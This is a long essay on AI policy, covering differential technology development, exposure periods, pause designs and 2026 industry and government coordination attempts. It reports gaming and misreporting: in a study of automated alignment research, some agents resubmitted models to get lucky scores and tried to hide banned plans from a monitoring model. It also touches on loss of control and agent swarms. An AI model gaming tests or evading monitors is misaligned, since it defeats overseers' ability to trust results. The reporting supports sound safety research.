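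The follow-up also relies on delay. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that Buterin proposed two measures for AI safety. One would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. The other is a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial hardware, which could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. He evidently did not expect defensive technology to be enough in every case.

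### The period of exposure

Bostrom wrote in 2002 of a "period of vulnerability" between the invention of dangerous nanotechnology and the deployment of adequate defences. A danger does most of its harm during such a period, while people have no defence against it. Differential development is supposed to reduce that harm by delaying the danger or speeding up the defence.

The following dates are invented to illustrate this. A threat arrives in year 3 and the defence against it in year 6.

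| Policy | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |
| Speed up the defence by two years | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| The same, but the work also brings the threat forward by a year | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Delay the threat by two years | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Delay both by two years | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |

In this example, speeding up the defence by two years does as much good as delaying the threat by two years. If the defensive work also speeds up the threat, it loses half of its benefit. The last row shows a blanket pause that delays the defence and the threat equally. It adds two years of safety before the threat arrives, but the period of exposure afterwards is as long as it would have been without the pause.

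Suppose that each year of exposure carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 14 per cent over three years, 10 per cent over two and 5 per cent over one. A pause that held the threat back until the defence was ready would remove all of the three-year risk. Speeding up the defence so that exposure lasted one year instead of three would remove about 65 per cent of it. If the work also brought the threat forward by a year, exposure would last two years and the reduction would fall to about 32 per cent.

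The defence has to be in use by the date in the table. A vaccine that scientists invent in year 4 shortens nothing if hospitals don't receive it until year 6. But work on a defence can still be worthwhile after the threat has arrived. The original version of *Differential technology development* (2022) says the approach may be useful even late in a harmful technology's spread.

### Why acceleration seems cheap

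Solar power is Sandberg's main example of a deliberate and peaceful acceleration. At first it cost too much to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and companies kept investing, and nobody had to give up electricity while the price came down. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price by almost 90 per cent.

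AI has also sped up some science, and in at least one case outsiders have checked the result. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. DeepMind entered it in a blind contest in 2020, whose organisers withheld structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Independent assessors found that many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. This doesn't show that AlphaFold has saved lives, because finding a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug that must still go through trials. AlphaFold is a specialised system, so a pause on frontier AI need not have stopped it.

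Acceleration like this easily passes the consistency test from the earlier worked example, which used a threshold of 100 million deaths. It uses money and researchers' time, and neither loss comes close to that threshold.

Those costs can be large. Sandberg says the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of the US budget. Money spent on defences against AI could also have gone to fighting malaria or providing clean water. Sandberg expects new funding to meet much less resistance than bans or cuts, except when people think they are competing for a fixed sum.

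He also argues that acceleration needs less agreement than a ban. If many groups can each release a dangerous technology, one group's misjudgement is enough to cause harm, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A protective technology, by contrast, needs only one willing funder. If ten funders consider a useful project and each has an 80 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is still an 89 per cent chance that at least one will fund it.

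The argument assumes that the project is protective. If it is dangerous, and each of the ten has only a 10 per cent chance of missing the danger, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them funds it.

### Predicting which technologies protect

People have often been wrong about what a technology would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no reason to stop the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev from publishing his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar. American engineers translated his book and used it to build a stealth bomber.

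Nielsen thinks the difficulty would remain even with good forecasts, because the same technology can be both defensive and offensive. A missile shield protects the country that has it. But that country may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, and its enemy may attack before the shield is finished. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it from the other side. *Beyond Defensive Technology* similarly argues that a country with better bunkers might start more wars.

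Bostrom's own 2002 paper gives the most awkward example for AI. It lists superintelligence among the technologies most worth speeding up, because superintelligence could help with many other dangers and people would have to face its dangers eventually. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence differential development. He suggests that people may apply the label based on whatever danger worries them at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. This resembles Sunstein's complaint that people apply the precautionary principle to whatever risk they happen to notice.

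Sandberg accepts that these judgements are often unreliable but doesn't think they are always impossible. He finds the effects of a technology easier to foresee when the risk comes from one of its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. His criteria for choosing protective technologies include these:

- The technology acts directly on the problem, with few indirect effects.
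- People can measure whether it works without first settling a moral dispute.
- It improves on a technical core that already exists.
- Funding can speed it up, which is most likely in neglected fields.
- It can spread to wherever people need it.
- People can make the technology itself safe.

Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA does well by these criteria. It blocks a known route to a dangerous virus, companies already have software to build on, and testers can count how many dangerous orders it misses. Encryption that quantum computers can't break is another good candidate. Sandberg reports that Google and the US National Security Agency are among those racing to adopt it before such computers become powerful enough to threaten current codes.

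Alignment research fits this approach less well. Sandberg considers it a clear case for acceleration, since powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it arrived before anyone knew how to make it safe. But he warns that the approach works poorly for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are varied and hard to predict. A method that makes AI agents more reliable is useful for almost everything agents do, including research on more powerful AI.

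### Safety research that advances capability

Safety researchers helped develop a technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train the model, partly to make AI systems do what people want. The technique also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted a great deal of investment in more capable models. Companies might well have found something similar before long, so the research may have changed the timing only a little, but it is still hard to classify as purely defensive.

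Defensive work shortens the period of exposure only if it brings the defence forward by more than it brings the threat forward. In the illustration, it brought the defence forward by two years and the threat by one, so it was worth doing. Had it brought the defence forward by one year and the threat by two, exposure would have grown from three years to four.

The paralysis objection can arise again here, even when the work is worth doing. Suppose a safety method makes agents reliable enough for companies to let them run AI research with little supervision, and there is some evidence for each step from there to a loss of control. The version of the principle that restricts activities with a plausible route to 100 million deaths would then restrict the safety research too. Defenders of the research could answer that it only hastens a danger that was coming anyway. But critics who count delaying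 a cure as a harm should also count hastening a danger as one.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing projects carefully. Work on detecting deception, for example, probably speeds up AI less than work on making agents finish long tasks. They can also keep some results private, though this makes it harder for others to check or use them.

### Automated alignment researchers

If AI speeds up AI research, it could also speed up research on making AI safe. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asks how alignment can keep up now that models help develop their successors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical account of the same project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have many more promising ideas than people to pursue them, which makes human researchers the bottleneck.

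A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. In it, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

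Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's code and scores but not the test questions. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program also disqualified any method that made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

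Chen and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking and 82 per cent for deception, but only 41 per cent for power-seeking and 26 per cent for sycophancy. The best method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test the agents had not been working towards. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

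The agents also did better than people, although Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had only one attempt, whereas the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per fault, some of which would have scored well by luck. The difference in price is more striking, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a person $150.

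Another experiment comes closer to the situation that worries people about superintelligence, where a weaker system has to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on a set of automated audits, while Anthropic's full alignment training for the released version closed 72 per cent. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audits covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

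This is good evidence that AI can speed up safety work on faults people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to harder problems. There is no test for a fault that nobody has noticed, so the agents would have no test result to improve. The study also didn't test whether the gains would last if developers then trained the models extensively on other tasks.

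Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a banned plan from the model reviewing it. The monitors caught these attempts, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents didn't try very hard to hide what they were doing, and a more capable agent might try harder.

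The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train. More serious faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment long and expensive. Chen and colleagues' most important caveat is that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The period of exposure could then grow even though safety research had become faster.

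The study doesn't measure how much its method would speed up capability research. But the method, in which agents propose a change, train a model, check the score and try again, would work for any ability with a good test. Anthropic staff ran the study on Anthropic's models, so a replication by outsiders would be useful, and the published code should make that easier.

### Dangers without a timely defence

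Some dangers may have no good defence, or none that people could build in time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers whether technology could reach a level at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated by default. One of his examples is a do-it-yourself biology kit that lets anyone with basic training kill millions. Sandberg gives nuclear weapons as a historical near miss. They require rare materials and expensive factories, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. If people could have made them from household ingredients, the discovery might well have ended civilisation.

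Speeding up defensive technology helps against a danger like this only if someone can invent a defence. Even then, attack may be much easier than defence, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while defenders may have to protect every hospital and power station. Early access lets defenders repair software before an attacker reaches it, but they can't repair everyone's immune system in a few months.

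Loss of control could be the hardest case. A misaligned superintelligence might defeat any defence people had prepared, so they would need a reliable way to align or contain it before building it. Even a short period without one could be too long. If alignment takes 20 years to solve and superintelligence is five years away, bringing the solution forward by ten years still leaves a five-year gap.

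Speeding up defensive technology might still help by giving people better information. A test that shows how far alignment research has to go could persuade governments to slow AI development, even if the research is too slow to protect anyone.

### A precaution or a complement to one

Whether acceleration counts as a precaution depends partly on what the principle requires. One of Steel's versions calls for a substitute whenever a feasible one exists, and paying to develop a substitute fits that version well. The version in the worked example requires people to stop or significantly restrict the dangerous activity, which a grant for alignment research doesn't do.

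Relying on acceleration alone also has a practical problem, because almost any AI company can say that its work will help with disease or defence. The 2002 argument applied such reasoning even to superintelligence. Without some restraint on dangerous technology, a policy of speeding up beneficial technology may be hard to distinguish from speeding up everything.

Speeding up beneficial technology can make restraint much easier. Cheap solar panels reduce what people give up when a government taxes carbon. Similarly, faster safety research could shorten the pause needed in AI development.

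Suppose that the threat in the earlier illustration is a superintelligence that nobody can control, and the defence is a way of controlling it. Without faster safety research, a frontier pause would have to delay superintelligence by three years, from year 3 to year 6. If superintelligence would have prevented nearly all of the 62 million deaths a year from ageing and disease, that pause could lead to 186 million deaths and would fail the consistency test at a threshold of 100 million. If faster safety research produced the defence two years sooner, a one-year pause would be enough. That pause could lead to 62 million deaths, so it would pass.

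This works only if the research can continue during the pause. The experiments in the August study would need very little computing power. By MIRI's figures, a half-hour run on one advanced chip uses about a five-thousandth of the computation at which its draft agreement would start monitoring training, and 200 such runs would use less than a twentieth. The agents ran on an existing model, which people could keep using. But the draft also bans research into better ways of training general models, which includes research on some alignment methods. Governments would have to exempt those methods, and to do so they would have to decide which training methods make AI safer and which mainly make it more capable.

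Faster safety research also shortens the pause only by the amount of time it saves. If the research arrived one year sooner instead of two, the pause would have to last two years and could lead to 124 million deaths, again above the threshold.

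## Costs that narrowing a slowdown does not remove

A narrower slowdown delays fewer cures, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 other ways a pause can do harm. Some of these harms shrink as a slowdown narrows. For example, a halt to all AI development might cause a recession, and Bostrom fears that people would then see the world as a fight over a fixed supply of resources. A limit on a few giant training runs would leave businesses with the AI they already use. Badly designed rules would also hold up fewer useful applications if they covered fewer models.

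Other harms depend mainly on who takes part in a slowdown, how governments enforce it and how it ends. Even a ban on a single training run could let a careless rival take the lead. Campaigning for even a narrow slowdown can also do harm. Bostrom worries that some campaigners might become violent, that AI companies might close ranks and play down the risks, and that the attention might intensify competition between countries. He adds that even a failed campaign could do some good, such as making people more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

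### Work that moves to someone else

If one company or country stops, others can hire its researchers and win its customers. The work may then continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.

A single company or country that pauses frontier development loses the most ground to competitors, because it gives up the most valuable models and its pause may last much longer than its lead. Conditional halts have a related problem, because the developer with the strictest tests will stop most often. Capability restrictions send some users to open-weight models with weaker safeguards. Speeding up defensive research largely avoids these problems because nobody has to stop.

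A simple model shows how much one developer can achieve by stopping. Suppose it accounts for a share *s* of the total risk, and a pause by every developer would remove all of that risk. When it stops, rivals take up a share *d* of its dangerous work, which is *k* times as risky in their hands. Then:

Protective force = *s* × (1 − *d* × *k*)

If the developer accounts for 40 per cent of the risk, its halt has this protective force:

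| Share of its work that rivals take up | Rivals equally careful | Rivals' work twice as risky |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 75% | 10% | −20% |

In the bottom right corner, the halt makes a catastrophe more likely. If the evidence for that result is as good as the evidence for the original danger, the halt fails the consistency test even when the threshold is extinction, and exempting medical AI wouldn't help. But nobody has measured *d* or *k* for AI companies, and a critic who says that rivals will take over the work needs some evidence for that claim.

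The delay also depends on how soon rivals catch up. Suppose four developers would reach a dangerous level of capability after 12, 15, 24 and 30 months. If only the leader stops, the danger arrives three months late, even if the leader stops for years. If the top two stop, it arrives a year late, and if the top three stop, 18 months late.

In this example, the second developer's participation adds nine months, three times what the leader gains alone. The real race may be similar. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. An agreement between those two could therefore gain much more time than either could alone, but whichever is behind would also have the most to gain by refusing.

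Bostrom still considers a voluntary halt by the leading AI developer relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up, which limits both the harm it can do and the protection it can provide.

### Exemptions, cheating and enforcement

A government can stop work from moving between domestic companies by making them all halt, but it may exempt its own armed forces. AI research would then shift from companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Bostrom also fears that the military might do alignment work less competently, and that a small group might use AI to seize power.

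Capability restrictions are the most likely to include a military exemption, because armed forces want the abilities that developers restrict. However, the exemption would do the most damage under a frontier pause, because the military would then have the only models above the limit and outside researchers would have nothing comparable to study.

An international agreement could cover military projects too. Each country would be tempted to cheat while the others complied, and even false accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Conditional halts are especially vulnerable to such disputes. Inspectors can count chips, but two governments might disagree about what a test result means, or about whether a developer had trained its model to pass. A frontier pause that also bans some research has a similar weakness.

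Stricter enforcement makes cheating harder but requires more surveillance, which a government could later use for other purposes. Bostrom sees some risk that a global enforcement system would eventually lead to totalitarianism. The danger is greatest with a long frontier pause, because inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers as algorithms improved.

Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for a close race between the United States and China. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle, which they could do without judging anyone's research. But the period might be too short to solve the problem that prompted the agreement.

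### False alarms and endless pauses

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would be more useful. Warnings can lose credibility even if nobody acts on them, because people may stop listening when no catastrophe follows. A pause that prevents a catastrophe could also look like a response to a false alarm, because the catastrophe never happens.

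Conditional halts are the most exposed to this problem because each one rests on a claim about a particular model. Even with the better of the two ordinary tests in the earlier example, more than half of the halts would stop safe models. The policy might still be sensible, but people could lose patience with it after a few such halts.

The opposite danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. People often give much more weight to immediate consequences than to distant ones, a tendency called hyperbolic discounting. Decision-makers may therefore postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the planned date arrives.

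Delays can continue endlessly even if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons to wait will have taken over. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, so he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that controls the timing.

A frontier pause under a worldwide agreement, such as MIRI's draft, is therefore the most likely to become permanent. If a company halts alone, competitors may force it to resume before the pause has achieved anything. Including more countries makes a pause less likely to end too early but more likely to become permanent, and covering fewer models doesn't remove either risk.

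### PauseAI's replies

The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause on the largest general models. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* responds to many of these concerns.

PauseAI responds to the worry about pausing too early by arguing that the chance of an imminent catastrophe is already high enough to justify a pause. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people facing an uncertain deadline should plan for the earliest possible date. It adds that a treaty could take years to negotiate, so campaigners can't wait until the danger is close. These are good reasons to start negotiating early, but the public could still lose patience if a pause begins too soon.

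PauseAI agrees that national pauses might fail, since the country that pauses loses AI's benefits while the risks remain global. It proposes a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It expects governments to detect secret projects by tracking chip sales and looking for the buildings and power supplies that large clusters need. It also expects politicians to weaken its proposal, and concedes that a national pause or a badly enforced international one might be worse than none. This concession is serious because most slowdowns that governments are likely to adopt soon would be either national or badly enforced.

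A pause could also give less careful companies time to catch up. PauseAI replies that it wants development to resume only when people know how to build frontier AI safely, so no company should be building unsafe AI after the pause. That works only if governments can still enforce the safety requirement on more companies.

The same condition is meant to prevent an endless pause, since development would resume once provably safe AI could be built and there was broad technical and democratic agreement about it. But if nobody can make a compelling safety case for such models, as Westover fears, the condition might never be met. PauseAI would allow some approved training runs so that researchers could keep learning, which makes a permanent pause less likely but still possible.

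### Attempts to slow down together in 2026

Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by the summer of 2026, many leaders of AI companies thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but none could slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

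On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

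The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the open letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi strongly endorsed their request and took the letter as a sign that many employees are terrified of how fast automated AI research could go.

The US government could already hold back individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. But the letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier, which would require slowing developers in several countries together.

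*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower progress now. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well. He compares studying alignment risks in those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models much more informative, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

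Amodei also warns that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If no such takeover happens by then, his later warnings may lose some credibility, even if this warning led companies to prevent one.

Under his three-step plan, each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says some agreements between companies face legal obstacles and will need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on a law, and that he supports keeping advanced chips from China.

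Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right" without proposing a policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model from the public gives little protection against losing control of it inside the company.

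Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip controls made that accusation easier to believe, but dropping the controls might have made other governments less willing to slow down.

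Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to talk, and after their summit in late September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The reporting channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't let either country check whether the other has stopped a training run.

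On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could help verify a slowdown, but Trump had said three days before signing that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

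The companies tried again on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says OpenAI wants common standards so that companies testing their systems for longer don't lose out to faster rivals. OpenAI said its pause in September had hurt it competitively.

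Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI doesn't say who would check that companies respect the limits or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement between developers, whereas Amodei wants a law. A law could bind every American developer, but not Chinese ones.

Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi takes this as an objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that everyone joined. The answer would show how much of his opposition depends on who joins and how much on AI's benefits.

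Anthropic has adopted only its 14-day waiting period. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the second figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Even if six more generations of models came before a dangerous one, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. A company acting alone may be unable to wait much longer than that. But a pledge to slow down only if every rival does may never take effect, and Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June version "a pledge that never has to be kept".

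### Building the ability to pause

The July letter's idea of preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet could avoid some of these problems. Judging by the proposals discussed earlier, governments would need to track AI chips, verify what data centres are doing and agree on who could order a slowdown. Companies would need secure systems and outside evaluators. Anthropic has begun some of this work. METR, which now assesses the company's models and safety practices, reported in November that they were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Governments would need information like this to decide when to act.

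These preparations take money and staff, and companies have to let outsiders see valuable secrets. Moving engineers to security work may slow the development of new products. But companies can keep training and selling models, so few patients would have to wait longer for a cure.

The preparations therefore easily pass the consistency test on delayed cures, even with a threshold of 100 million deaths. As with the notification rule, only a version of the principle with a milder precaution would recommend them. They could still do serious harm if a government used the monitoring system to control its citizens, or if they made it easier to begin a pause that never ended. Either harm would require decisions that nobody has yet made. Governments could reduce the danger by monitoring only large data centres and letting the power to order a pause expire unless legislators renew it.

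However, an unused ability to pause does little to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a well-prepared pause would have a protective force of 75 per cent, and there is a 20 per cent chance that governments would use it in time. Its expected protective force is then 15 per cent. Without preparation, a hurried pause might leak so badly that its protective force was only 25 per cent, or 5 per cent after allowing for the same chance of use.

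Preparation could also change how willing governments are to pause. If being able to check on rivals doubled the chance of a pause to 40 per cent, the expected protective force would rise to 30 per cent. But if people became complacent because they thought they could always stop later, and the chance of a pause fell to 5 per cent, the protective force would be less than 4 per cent, leaving the world slightly worse off than with no preparation.

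Like Bostrom's swimmer, a government that is able to pause may keep deciding that today is too soon, because stopping has immediate drawbacks while the danger is uncertain. Trump's refusal to slow AI down and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge suggest that this risk is real. OpenAI's September pause is a more encouraging example, although it lasted only 11 days.

A law could make the decision harder to postpone by starting a slowdown automatically. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would work this way. Legislators would still have to pass the law, and a later government could repeal it or grant exemptions.
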